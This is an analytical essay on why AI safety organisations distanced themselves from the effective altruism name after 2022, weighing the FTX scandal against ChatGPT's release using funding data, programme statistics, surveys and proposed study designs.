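The archived web pages that could measure the earlier trend could also let a researcher compare policy groups with technical research groups before and after November 2022. Suppose half of the technical groups used the EA name before FTX collapsed. If only a tenth of the policy groups did, they had their own reason to avoid it. If half of the policy groups also used the name, then dropped it much faster than the technical groups, their incentive to avoid it must have grown after 2022, although ChatGPT could have caused that as easily as FTX.

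An experiment with congressional staff could better separate the effect of the scandals from the effect of belonging to any movement. Researchers would show everyone the same AI proposal but randomly attribute it to a think tank with no stated affiliation, one affiliated with EA, or one affiliated with a movement that has had no scandal. Half of those who saw the EA version would also read a reminder about Bankman-Fried. If staff trusted both movements' think tanks equally little, and the reminder made no difference, the problem would be having a movement label at all. If they distrusted only the EA think tank, or trusted it much less after the reminder, the scandals would be more to blame. Nobody appears to have run such a test, but the neutral names chosen before 2022 suggest that policy groups would have kept some distance from EA even without the scandals.

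## AI-specific funding, student groups and training programmes

A student who wants to work on AI safety may never have to think about the EA name, because organisations that deal only with AI offer courses, mentors, grants and jobs. A policy group, by contrast, has to consider whether the name will hurt it in Congress.

EA once supplied most AI safety funding, student groups and training programmes, partly because universities did not. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that early funders had to choose people in a field with no specialised curriculum, established university programmes or credentials. Being known in EA circles probably helped applicants, since funders had little other evidence of their ability. Funders then paid for online courses, research forums and mentoring programmes such as MATS. A place on a competitive programme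 is better evidence of a researcher's ability than membership of a movement, so each new programme made an EA connection less useful.

Coefficient Giving, EA's largest funder, can now describe the whole route into the field without mentioning EA. Its 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, recommends BlueDot and 80,000 Hours' AI material to beginners, 80,000 Hours' job board to people who want full-time work, and the funder's own Project Tailwind to those who want to start an organisation.

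This work began long before the scandals and doesn't require anyone to dislike EA. Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy started supporting AI safety in 2015, when there were few obvious projects to fund, so it concentrated on academic research, new institutions and training. Some of the later separation may simply have resulted from that investment.

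### Five applications to one

In June 2023 an organiser who had helped set up AI safety groups at MIT, and had earlier run Stanford's EA student group, reported that MIT's AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as its EA programmes over the past year, with similar outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students who had done well in international science and mathematics competitions, or had significant research experience, took part in the AI safety programmes, while very few took part in the EA ones. Graduate students and professors were also more interested in AI safety groups. The organiser believed the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly smaller ratios.

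The organiser mentioned EA's damaged reputation as one reason among many to put more effort into AI safety groups, but thought the scandals had affected top students' opinion of EA much less than expected. Most saw FTX as an example of crypto being crazy or fake. The organiser's other reasons would have applied without any scandal. For instance, technical material attracts technical people, and many people working full-time on AI risk are not mainly motivated by impartial altruism. Spending money on retreats, offices and organisers' salaries also looks less odd when a group doesn't call itself altruistic.

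These figures come from one person, who was arguing for more AI safety groups and gave the ratio without the underlying numbers. The two programmes also covered different subjects. A computer science student might apply for an alignment course to learn about language models, but would not have that reason to join a discussion of charity, whatever either group was called.

The larger problem is that there is no ratio from before November 2022. Suppose, using invented figures, that each kind of programme then drew 100 applications a year. The five-to-one ratio could have come from ChatGPT raising AI safety applications to 500, from the scandals cutting EA applications to 20, or from a mix of the two, with AI safety rising to 250 and EA falling to 50. If the ratio was already five to one in 2021, neither event is needed to explain it. Georgia Tech's spring 2022 course drew mostly students from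 outside the EA group that ran it, which suggests that AI safety was attracting a different audience before FTX collapsed.

That audience still met many of EA's ideas. The organiser thought, with low confidence, that the most involved students were asking how to reduce existential risk as much as possible, a very EA way to approach a career. Effective altruists ran many of the groups and had written much of the reading. The organiser also conceded that many of the people likely to have the most impact had come to AI through EA and would not have started in an AI safety group.

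*Why EA Community building* argued for keeping EA groups, from the point of view of the CEA team that supports them. It accepted that some talented people would like the AI safety framing but not the EA one. But it argued that others are drawn by the question of how to do the most good, and that a network of people who care about EA's ideas would be valuable if the risks from AI turned out differently than expected. It also expressed the hope that effective altruists would not form too large a majority among people working on the most important problems, partly because the FTX crisis had started a debate about whether they trusted one another too much. The scandal could therefore encourage some separation even among people who weren't worried about EA's image.

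One commenter challenged this defence by asking why donors should keep funding EA in general if they pay for EA groups mainly to find recruits for AI safety. Before AI safety groups existed, the answer was easy, because EA groups were one of the few ways to find such recruits.

### The appeal of the name without a scandal

In three pilot studies, Rethink Priorities tested how people respond to EA's vocabulary. In the third, about 1,200 British adults read the names and short descriptions of several causes and ideas and rated how much they liked each on a seven-point scale. Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to match the population, including how people had voted in the 2024 general election. The study therefore took place well after FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release.

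AI safety averaged 6.00, the reduction of global catastrophic risks 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Effective altruism was level with effective giving. The gaps can also be expressed as a probability of superiority, where 50% means no preference. Rethink Priorities used the same measure for its members' satisfaction before and after FTX. A person had about a 78% chance of liking AI safety more than longtermism, but only a 61% chance of liking it more than effective giving. AI safety therefore had a clear advantage over longtermism and a modest one over effective altruism.

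The survey materials did not mention Bankman-Fried, and if Britons know as little about EA as Americans do, hardly any respondents could have been thinking of him. In that case, the preference for AI safety would have given organisations a reason to use the cause's name even without the FTX scandal.

But ChatGPT might be responsible for some of that preference. AI had come last in the surveys of public priorities that MacAskill cited in 2022. Those surveys asked a different question, so they don't show that AI safety became more popular, but they are a reason to doubt that the study would have had the same result before ChatGPT. Respondents also rated every item side by side, and Rethink Priorities noted that this encourages comparisons a student who sees a single poster would never make. It also warned against relying too heavily on pilot results.

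The second study randomly divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups, who saw terms alone, descriptions alone, or both. People liked the term "effective altruism" considerably less than its description, largely because more of them gave a neutral answer when they saw only the term. "Effective giving" did about as well with or without a description. This suggests that the EA name's main disadvantage with the general public is that its meaning is unclear. The study didn't test "AI safety", but the meaning of that term is probably easier to guess.

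Organisations could not have known all this in 2023. The researchers set up prediction markets on some of the results before publishing them. Traders gave a 72% chance that Britons would prefer effective giving to AI safety, and a 67% chance that effective altruism would beat the reduction of global catastrophic risks. Both forecasts were wrong. If people naming an AI safety group had similar expectations, their reason for dropping EA was not that they knew the public liked it less.

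The first study, of about 1,400 Americans, described AI risk either as the need to make advanced AI safe through research and regulation or as a possible threat of human extinction. Across the causes tested, people generally preferred the milder descriptions. An organisation that replaces "effective altruism" with "AI safety" therefore still has to decide how much to say about extinction.

### The lost FTX grants

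The staff of FTX's Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), they said they were "devastated" that the fund would apparently be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

The fund had given an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, including $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for research on alignment theory at Cornell. At that pace, it would have given more in a full year than the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent in 2023, under a similarly narrow definition of AI safety. Recipients of FTX money also had to return many of the donations they had received after 11 August, as part of the bankruptcy process. Open Philanthropy opened emergency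 applications for organisations that had lost grants, but it had raised its standards for funding.

*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a 2023 survey of donors, estimated that FTX's collapse had cut expected funding for longtermist work by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. EA's Long-Term Future Fund was about $450,000 a month short, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for EA community-building, was about $550,000 short.

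The scandals' separate effect, the S in the earlier sum, therefore has at least two parts:

S = R + M

R is the effect of EA's damaged reputation, and M is the effect of the lost money. If FTX had failed without fraud, only because crypto prices fell, its grants would still have disappeared, so M would remain, but R would be close to zero.

The loss of FTX's money could have separated AI safety from EA or made it more dependent on the movement. A university organiser who had expected FTX money for an EA group might have started an AI safety group instead, because another donor was willing to pay for one. But many of the remaining donors were themselves connected to EA. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes five small new funders that reflect both possibilities. Two focused on AI, two on longtermist grants in general and one on charities that support EA's other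 work. Four of the five planned to give a total of $8.5–9.7 million that year, though it was unclear how much of that was additional money. They could replace only a small part of what FTX had promised.

### One dominant funder

After FTX collapsed, AI safety depended heavily on Open Philanthropy and its main backer, the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. In late 2024, Benjamin Todd estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and often 80% of a single organisation's funding (*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*).

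Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding depends on what counts as AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put its giving in 2024 at $63.6 million, compared with $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy therefore gave 79% of the three funders' total. But Coefficient Giving puts its commitments for that year at $168 million, because it includes security and field-building. If the other two figures stayed the same, its share would be 91%.

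A funder this large can influence what organisations call themselves without mentioning names. The 2023 working group's summary reported that Open Philanthropy's team was already moving towards particular causes, which gave organisers who wanted its money a reason to do the same. Good Ventures also stopped funding some kinds of work. Todd guessed that organisations in those categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher in one recent round of grants. They needed other donors, whether or not they had anything against EA.

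Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted AI safety to have more donors. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures held a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. Its main argument for a wider range of donors was political. Conservative groups benefit from having recognisably conservative donors, it said, and groups that work on European policy benefit from having European ones. Many grantees also wanted less than half of their money to come from any single source. None of these reasons involves FTX, and all of them would apply to a large donor from any movement.

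### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, the EA movement's largest funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its old name had never included EA, so the change did not remove the label, but its reasons for the change help to show whether it was trying to distance itself from the movement.

The organisation's first director of communications, who had joined in summer 2024, explained the name change in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Many outsiders thought that Open Philanthropy was just another name for Good Ventures, although it increasingly worked with other donors. Some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI, and some grant seekers thought it was George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The word "Open" had partly referred to unusual transparency, such as publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an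 expert, but this had become impractical as the organisation grew. Its leaders debated a change in February 2025 and hired a naming agency, but planned to keep the old name if they did not find a new one they loved.

The figures support the main reason. The organisation directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, over $200 million in 2025. Neither the story of the name nor the chief executive's essay announcing it mentions EA or FTX. The omission could be tactful, since a grantmaker seeking new billionaire donors has little to gain from reminding them of Bankman-Fried. But the stated reasons are specific and enough to explain the new name. According to the essay (Coefficient Giving, 2025), the organisation also still ranks causes as EA does, by how important, neglected and tractable they are.

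The organisation also turned its internal programmes into funds that outside donors can join, a less noticed change that may matter more for the separation. Someone who worries about AI but has no interest in malaria or chicken welfare can now give to AI safety alone, with advice from the same specialists. Like a student who takes an AI safety course, this donor does not need to accept EA's whole range of causes.

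### Newer sources of money

Governments and companies entered the field soon after ChatGPT was released. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce, more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year by the narrow estimate. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for safety research over two years, though $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. In October an industry body that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund, and in December OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants. Four companies were also spending an estimated total of $32 million a year on safety research by their own staff.

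The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide to philanthropic funders, provides figures for estimating how far the field has diversified since. The table gives them in millions of dollars. Many are rough guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
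| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | at least 50 |
| **Total** | **554** | **at least 1,780** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **at most 56%** |

If these forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving's share will fall substantially in one year even though its giving more than doubles. Other donors' giving would dilute its share, the same pattern seen earlier with organisations. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as its own count for the whole of 2025.

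Some of the newer money still comes from people with a history in EA. Jonas Vollmer, who argued against the EA name in 2021, co-founded Macroscopic Ventures, which has changed its name twice. The OpenAI Foundation's money more clearly comes from outside the movement. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs its work on AI risks. It made no AI safety grants in 2025, so its money cannot explain why anyone dropped the EA name before then.

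### Programmes that replaced EA's services

Training programmes took over finding and preparing recruits. BlueDot's courses had trained over 4,500 people by October 2025, and the total has more than doubled since. In 2026 BlueDot also began making small, fast grants to people and new projects in AI safety, and planned to give about $4 million that year. Newcomers used to need a local EA group and an EA fund to get training and a first grant, but can now get both from BlueDot.

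MATS became the best-known way to get AI safety research experience. It received 460 applications for its summer programme in 2023 and accepted about 60, or 13%. By its own count, four in five alumni later find jobs in the field, some of them with AI companies or the US government. Kairos supports university AI safety groups, much as CEA supports university EA groups.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours moved in the same direction without leaving EA. In 2025 it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought people had limited time to influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since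 2016, but had continued to produce new advice on many others.

It planned to keep its old articles online but do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and to put less effort into building the EA community. It recommended that other organisations fill the gap, and mentioned that Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good already gave advice beyond AI.

80,000 Hours said that its values had not changed and described them as "deeply informed by the principles of effective altruism". Its staff had compared causes, as EA recommends, and concluded that AI deserved nearly all their attention. The reasons it gave for the shift were the speed of AI progress and a ranking of causes that was older than FTX. Scandals are a poor explanation for the shift, because an organisation trying to escape the EA name would hardly have restated its debt to EA while announcing the change.

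For newcomers, the effect could still resemble a separation. In 2015, 80,000 Hours offered them advice on several causes and introduced them to a movement that compared those causes. It now mainly offers ways to work on AI, and people can take a job through its website without learning how the organisation chose that problem.

### Counting organisations and staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff worked at AI safety organisations by September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and non-technical staff, who cover policy, governance and advocacy, from 100 to 500. Even if everyone from 2022 had stayed, nearly two-thirds of the 2025 workforce would have been new.

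The analysis also lists organisations and their founding years in a table grouped by date. A few, such as OpenAI, appear in both columns because they do both kinds of work.

| Founded | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | 16 | 19 |
| 2021–2022 | 23 | 6 |
| 2023–2024 | 25 | 18 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **69** | **45** |

Technical organisations appeared at almost the same rate in the two years after 2022 as in the two years before, so neither FTX's collapse nor ChatGPT started the boom in new technical organisations. The number of new non-technical organisations tripled, which fits the rise in public and political interest in AI. However, most of the organisations on the list are still open, and it may omit older ones that closed, which would make the recent years look busier by comparison.

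The dates show how far dilution alone could go. Of the 114 entries, 64 date from 2022 or earlier. In the invented example, 60% of organisations used the EA name in October 2022. If none of them had dropped it and no newcomer had adopted it, the share in 2025 would have been

60% × (64 ÷ 114) = 34%

So new organisations could have produced most of a fall from 60% to 30% over about three years, but not by October 2023, when most of them did not yet exist. A fall that fast would have required existing organisations to drop the name.

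None of the 114 entries, including those older than FTX, has "effective altruism" in its name. An organisation could have stopped describing itself as part of EA, but the list does not include such descriptions.

Some readers of the analysis thought its counts were too low, and others thought they were too high. A researcher at CHAI said it counted ten people there when about 18 did technical safety work, and that it left out many Chinese groups. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on risks from advanced AI. The CHAI researcher also objected that the method counts people employed at AI safety organisations, so it misses those who work on the subject elsewhere without using that label. Many of those people would not use the "effective altruism" label either.

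## Comparisons that could tell the explanations apart

Before-and-after figures for AI safety as a whole can't separate the effects of FTX's collapse from those of ChatGPT's release, so it is better to look at groups that one event affected much more than the other did. Four such comparisons are possible, and each has some evidence, though most of it is thin.

### Other causes that shared the scandals

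Global health, animal welfare and biosecurity groups with ties to EA had the same notorious donor as AI safety groups, but ChatGPT did not bring them a comparable rush of recruits. If the scandals were the main cause of AI safety's separation from the EA name, these groups should have dropped the name about as readily as AI safety groups did. Otherwise, they should have kept it, except where they lobby.

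The comparison must include only groups that once used the name. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 of 100 AI safety organisations called themselves EA and 36 of them stopped, while five of 100 global health charities called themselves EA and three of them stopped. In both fields, 60% of the groups that had the label gave it up, but counting only removals would make it seem that AI safety had abandoned EA twelve times as fast. Most malaria charities never had the label, but GiveWell did, writing in the movement's early years that it was "proud to be part of" effective altruism.

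Some organisations outside AI still use the name, at least on old pages. Giving What We Can lists itself among the advocates of EA on its page *What is effective altruism?*, but the page also uses the former names of Open Philanthropy and Charity Entrepreneurship, so perhaps nobody has revised it. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities to donors, still tells readers that leading figures in EA recommend it. This page may be out of date too, since the answer beside that one gives the world's human population as of December 2013. When ACE rebranded, about a decade after its founding, it mentioned several changes around it, including that the EA community "has evolved".

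Other groups have changed their names, though usually not from anything containing "effective altruism":

- In September 2022, before FTX fell, leaders of about 20 groups met at the Effective Animal Advocacy Coordination Forum, which is now the Animal Advocacy Strategy Forum. Duffy, in *2022 Effective Animal Advocacy Forum Survey*, mentions the new title without explaining it. Ten of the 25 people who answered the survey thought the movement had trouble appealing to those best able to contribute, so some may have wanted a broader name already.
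- Impactful Animal Advocacy became Hive, partly because people found the ten-syllable name too long and hard to remember.
- Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, became Ambitious Impact in February 2024. Joey and Sarek (2024), in *Ambitious Impact (AIM)*, explained that the organisation had outgrown its old name by adding programmes in grantmaking and research.

A network for consultants that had EA in its name became Consultants for Impact. It said it wanted more independence and a brand that could cover other philosophies as well as EA. Those reasons are consistent with the scandals having caused the change, but they would also have made sense in 2021, before the scandals.

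These cases show that the drift away from EA's vocabulary extended beyond AI, but not that it was unusually fast, because charities often change their names for ordinary reasons. To judge the speed, a researcher would need to compare it with the rate of renaming among similar charities with no connection to EA.

Donations may offer a cleaner test than names. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, found that EA Funds had only 6% more donors in December 2022 than in November, compared with an average November-to-December increase of 36% in the previous five years. FTX's collapse is an obvious reason for people to skip their end-of-year giving, while ChatGPT, then a few weeks old, is an unlikely one. Comparing EA Funds' animal welfare fund with ACE's fund for the charities it recommends would hold the cause constant and vary mainly the EA label. If only the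 EA-branded fund lost donors, the label would be the most likely reason. AnonymousEAForumAccount asked for donation figures from ACE, GiveWell and others to help explain the decline. Donors' behaviour can show only that the label had become a burden, though, and organisations might have kept it anyway.

Biosecurity is the closest match for AI safety. It also drew money and recruits from people worried about existential risk, so it was more closely tied to the EA name than global health was. It had ties to FTX as well, because Bankman-Fried had funded a pandemic-prevention lobbying group that his brother ran. If biosecurity groups dropped the name as quickly as AI safety groups did, ChatGPT would look much less important as a cause of the separation. The comparison's main flaw is that AI affected biosecurity too. Fear that chatbots would help people make biological weapons brought the two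 fields together after 2022, and the reporters who wrote about EA's influence in Washington covered both.

### AI safety groups with and without FTX's money

AI's rise to public attention affected all AI safety groups, but only some had taken money from FTX. If the scandals led groups to drop the EA name, FTX recipients should have dropped it sooner and more often than other groups of similar age and size. AI's rise would not explain that difference unless the recipients also did more policy work or attracted more newcomers.

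FTX's money was spread very unequally among many recipients. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, published the month after the bankruptcy, cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations connected with AI. Anthropic received $500 million, or about 94% of it. The others averaged less than half a million dollars each, so a study that only recorded whether an organisation had taken the money would put Anthropic in the same category as a group with one small grant. There may also be few organisations that took no FTX money to compare them with. The list of AI safety organisations used earlier has only 64 entries founded by the end of 2022. The two lists cover different kinds of organisation, but a large part of the field may have taken something from FTX.

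The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical alignment research, shows how this comparison could separate the effects of embarrassment from those of lost money. ARC received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation in 2022. It said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set aside the full sum to return. By 2024 it had paid the money back to the bankruptcy estate, minus its legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision "particularly straightforward" because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap.

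ARC therefore had an embarrassing donor but little lasting financial loss. A group that FTX had promised a grant but never paid lost money it had been counting on, but had never spent money that belonged to FTX's customers. If groups like ARC were quicker to drop the EA name, that would suggest reputation was the reason (the R in the earlier sum). If groups with unpaid promises were quicker, that would suggest the reason was money (M), perhaps because they had to look for donors outside EA. ARC alone can't settle this, because it is one organisation and its name never included EA.

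Comparing groups that took FTX's money with groups that didn't is biased because FTX didn't hand out its grants at random. It probably favoured groups that were already close to EA, which were more likely to have used the name in the first place. The comparison would also miss part of the scandals' effect, because groups that never took FTX's money still shared a name with Bankman-Fried and suffered for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of all groups would have dropped the name without any scandal, and that the scandals added 20 points for every group and another ten for recipients. Then 50% of recipients and 40% of other groups would drop it. The comparison would show an effect of ten points, although the scandals raised the figures by 30 and 20 points. A difference between the groups would therefore be good evidence that the FTX scandal contributed to the separation, but the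 lack of one would not show that it had no effect.

### Places with heavy and light coverage

ChatGPT became available in much of the world at once, while news coverage of the scandals presumably varied widely by place. If the scandals mattered most, groups in countries or universities with heavy coverage should have dropped the EA name faster than groups elsewhere. If ChatGPT mattered most, FTX coverage should make little difference among places with similar interest in AI.

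Nobody appears to have measured coverage for this purpose, but there are a few local reports. In reply to Leong (2024), *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*, James Herbert wrote that about 291 people completed introductory EA courses at Dutch universities in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. Organisers had told him that students were far less interested in EA programmes but very interested in AI safety ones. This resembles what the MIT organiser saw in the United States. If Dutch students read much less about Bankman-Fried than American students did, the similarity would be evidence against the scandals as the cause, but Herbert's figures don't cover what the students had read.

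Universities also had their own problems. Leong attributed much of the difficulty in Sydney to students coming to campus less after the pandemic. In May 2026, a new organiser at another university reported two incidents. Of about 200 people who visited the group's stall, one had come only to say that EA helps rich people feel good while they do harm. Another club later pulled out of a joint event because its members had concerns about EA. The organiser suspected that FTX was the reason for both, but the visitor had not mentioned it and the club had not explained its concerns.

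The most detailed account from outside the rich countries is *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC*, an EA Forum post from June 2023. (LMIC stands for low- and middle-income countries.) Its author worked on Condor Camp, which looked for Brazilian students who could help reduce existential risk, and had talked to dozens of organisers in other countries. The author divides the period into three phases:

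1. Until November 2022 money was plentiful, and explaining AI risk often meant explaining EA's ideas first.
2. From November 2022 to March 2023 grants dried up and the scandals made the work riskier. Professors in places like Brazil, India and Mexico warned newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult. AI safety "started to dissociate from EA".
3. From March 2023 people were willing to hear about AI risk directly. Projects that had covered several causes, including Condor Camp, began to concentrate on AI, and the distance from EA grew.

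The author places the surge of interest in AI safety around the pause letter of March 2023, rather than at ChatGPT's release. If that is right, the scandals were public for about four months before AI risk took off, not 19 days. A Brazilian group that dropped the EA name in January 2023 would probably have been reacting to the scandals or to the shortage of grants. But the March date is one person's recollection, in a post the author described as rushed, and Condor Camp's turn to AI came after March.

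Counting newspaper articles might be a poor way to measure exposure. The author thought the scandals did particular harm in countries where people had no earlier knowledge of AI safety to weigh against them. If so, ten articles in São Paulo could do more damage than a hundred in San Francisco. Search data might work better. AnonymousEAForumAccount looked at the searches that Google listed as most related to "effective altruism". One of the 19 was clearly negative in early 2022, and eight were in the summer of 2023, including "effective altruism cult". A researcher could repeat this for each country, though the results would mostly reflect FTX, which West believed had received vastly more coverage than the other scandals.

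The main flaw is that places with heavy coverage tend to differ in other ways. Stanford, where Bankman-Fried's parents taught law, and MIT, where he studied, had local reasons to follow the story. They also have some of the strongest AI departments in the world, so their students felt AI's rise early. Organisers everywhere also read the same EA Forum, and a group in a country whose newspapers ignored FTX might drop the name because American friends were worried about it. Comparing places with heavy and light coverage would then understate the scandal's effect.

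### Policy groups and technical groups

Comparing how often policy and technical groups used the EA name before November 2022 would show whether policy work had already given groups a reason to avoid it. If lobbying was the reason for later removals, policy groups should have dropped the name as they took up new bills. If the scandals were the reason, both kinds of group should have dropped it soon after FTX collapsed, though policy groups might have dropped it sooner if officials cared more about the fraud than machine learning researchers did.

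There is little evidence about officials beyond the second-hand report that they were unusually alarmed by FTX. West guessed that outsiders who disliked EA's brand were more likely to object to earning to give, or to EA's perceived ties to the technology industry, than to FTX. If he was right, a policy group would have had reason to be wary of the EA label even without the fraud.

The main flaw in this comparison is the small number of organisations, which better records wouldn't fix. The list of AI safety organisations has 25 non-technical and 39 technical entries founded by the end of 2022. As an invented example, suppose that 12 of the 25 and 20 of the 39 used the EA name, and that six of the 12 and five of the 20 later dropped it. Non-technical groups would then have dropped it at twice the rate of technical ones, 50% against 25%. But even if both kinds of group had been equally likely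 to drop the name, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in seven.

The comparison would be more informative if it included EA-linked organisations that lobby on other issues, such as farm animal welfare and pandemic prevention. If those organisations dropped the EA name as quickly as AI policy groups did, AI's rise would not be needed to explain the change. If AI policy groups dropped it much faster than both those organisations and technical AI groups, the likely cause would be a combination of policy work and public attention to AI.

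### How much would have happened anyway?

Even perfect data would leave a question about how to share out the blame. Suppose an organisation that uses the EA name in November 2022 drops it at a yearly rate of 0.05 because of the earlier trend, 0.15 because of AI's rise and 0.10 because of the scandals. All these rates are invented. A rate of 0.10 means that, at any moment, organisations are dropping the name at a pace of 10% a year of those that still have it. If the three causes work independently, their rates add up to 0.30. The chance that an organisation drops the name within three years is then

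1 − exp(−0.30 × 3) = 1 − exp(−0.9) = 59%

Without the scandals the rate falls to 0.20, and the chance becomes

1 − exp(−0.20 × 3) = 1 − exp(−0.6) = 45%

Of every 100 organisations, 59 drop the name, and 45 would have done so without the scandals. The scandals therefore account for about 14 of the 59 cases, or 24%.

Interviews would give a higher figure, about 20 of the 59 departures, because the scandals make up a third of the total rate (0.10 of 0.30). Those 20 directors could truthfully say that they dropped the name because of FTX, but six of their organisations would have dropped it within the three years anyway.

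The same method attributes 39% of cases to AI's rise and 11% to the earlier trend. Together with the scandals' 24%, that makes 74%. In the remaining 26%, at least two causes would each have been enough by the end of the three years, so removing one would have changed only the date. The scandals' share also shrinks as the period gets longer, and over a long enough period they would have done little except bring the change forward. If the rates stayed the same for ten years, 95% of organisations would drop the name with the scandals and 86% without them, so the scandals would account for only 9% of cases.

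The causes may also interact, as a commenter on Reardon's *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* suggested. If the interaction adds a further rate of 0.10 only when AI's rise and the scandals are both present, the total rate becomes 0.40, and the chance of dropping the name within three years rises to 70%.

| What is removed | Rate left | Chance within three years | Share of cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
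| Nothing | 0.40 | 70% | – |
| The scandals | 0.20 | 45% | 35% |
| AI's rise | 0.15 | 36% | 48% |
| The earlier trend | 0.35 | 65% | 7% |

Removing either the scandals or AI's rise now also removes the interaction between them, so each gets full credit for the cases that needed both. This double counting raises the total of their shares, while cases in which either cause alone would have been enough lower it. Here the total is about 90%. In the first few weeks, when hardly any organisation has had time to be moved by a second cause, it would be about 125%. The shares need not add up to 100% because each is measured against a different imagined world. "The scandals prevented or caused 35%" and "AI's rise caused 48%" can both be true without leaving 17% for everything else.

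To detect an interaction, one would need to see organisations in four situations. With the invented rates, these are the shares that would drop the name within three years:

| | Without the scandals | With the scandals |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI's rise** | 14% | 36% |
| **With AI's rise** | 45% | 59% if the causes act separately, 70% if they interact |

AI safety after 2022 experienced both the FTX scandal and the AI boom. Animal welfare and global health come close to being cases of the scandal without the boom, and AI safety before November 2022 comes close to being a case of neither. No part of AI safety experienced the boom without the scandal. The nearest substitute is countries that heard little about Bankman-Fried, so comparing coverage across countries is worthwhile even though it has the weakest data of the four comparisons.

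### Studies worth doing

The most useful study would be the search of archived web pages proposed earlier, extended to every EA cause and done month by month. The people reading the pages should not know the dates, in case they expect to find more removals after FTX.

Researchers would also need to know what counts as removing the effective altruism name. On 15 September 2022, eight weeks before FTX's bankruptcy, Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022) told donors that its parent organisation, the legal entity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, was being renamed the Effective Ventures Foundation because it now supported many other projects. A researcher who compared donation pages from August and December 2022 might notice that "effective altruism" had disappeared from the small print and wrongly attribute the change to FTX's collapse.

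Monthly records would also allow a test that doesn't depend on November 2022. A commenter on West's post expected Bankman-Fried's trial to damage opinions of EA again. His conviction is a poor test because it coincided with the Bletchley summit and came two weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman. Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024 is a better test because it put the fraud back in the news without any AI event on the scale of ChatGPT's release. A burst of removals of the EA name that spring, across several causes, would be hard to explain without the scandals. The lack of a burst would be weaker evidence, because the groups most worried about FTX might already have dropped the name.

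Websites show when a change became public, which can be long after it was decided. Open Philanthropy took nine months from debating a new name to announcing one. With the same delay, a group that decided to drop EA in September 2022 would have done so publicly in June 2023, and its website would seem to show a reaction to FTX or ChatGPT. Dated internal documents, such as board minutes, grant applications and instructions to web designers, could correct this because they record what people thought before they knew how events would turn out. Some internal documents certainly exist. The members of the 2023 working group exchanged memos, and *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC* is by someone who wrote two memos in the months after FTX fell, including one arguing that AI safety should slow its expansion around the world. Researchers should ask every organisation for the same kinds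 of document and report how many refuse, because groups that look good in their own records will be the most willing to share them.

An experiment could measure how much the EA label now hurts an organisation. Researchers could extend the experiment proposed earlier for congressional staff to machine learning researchers. They could also remind half of the people who see each label about FTX, instead of only half of those who see the EA label. They should ask participants to make decisions, such as whether to take a meeting or sign a joint letter, as well as say how much they like the organisation. Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* also varied the wording, but tested it on the general public.

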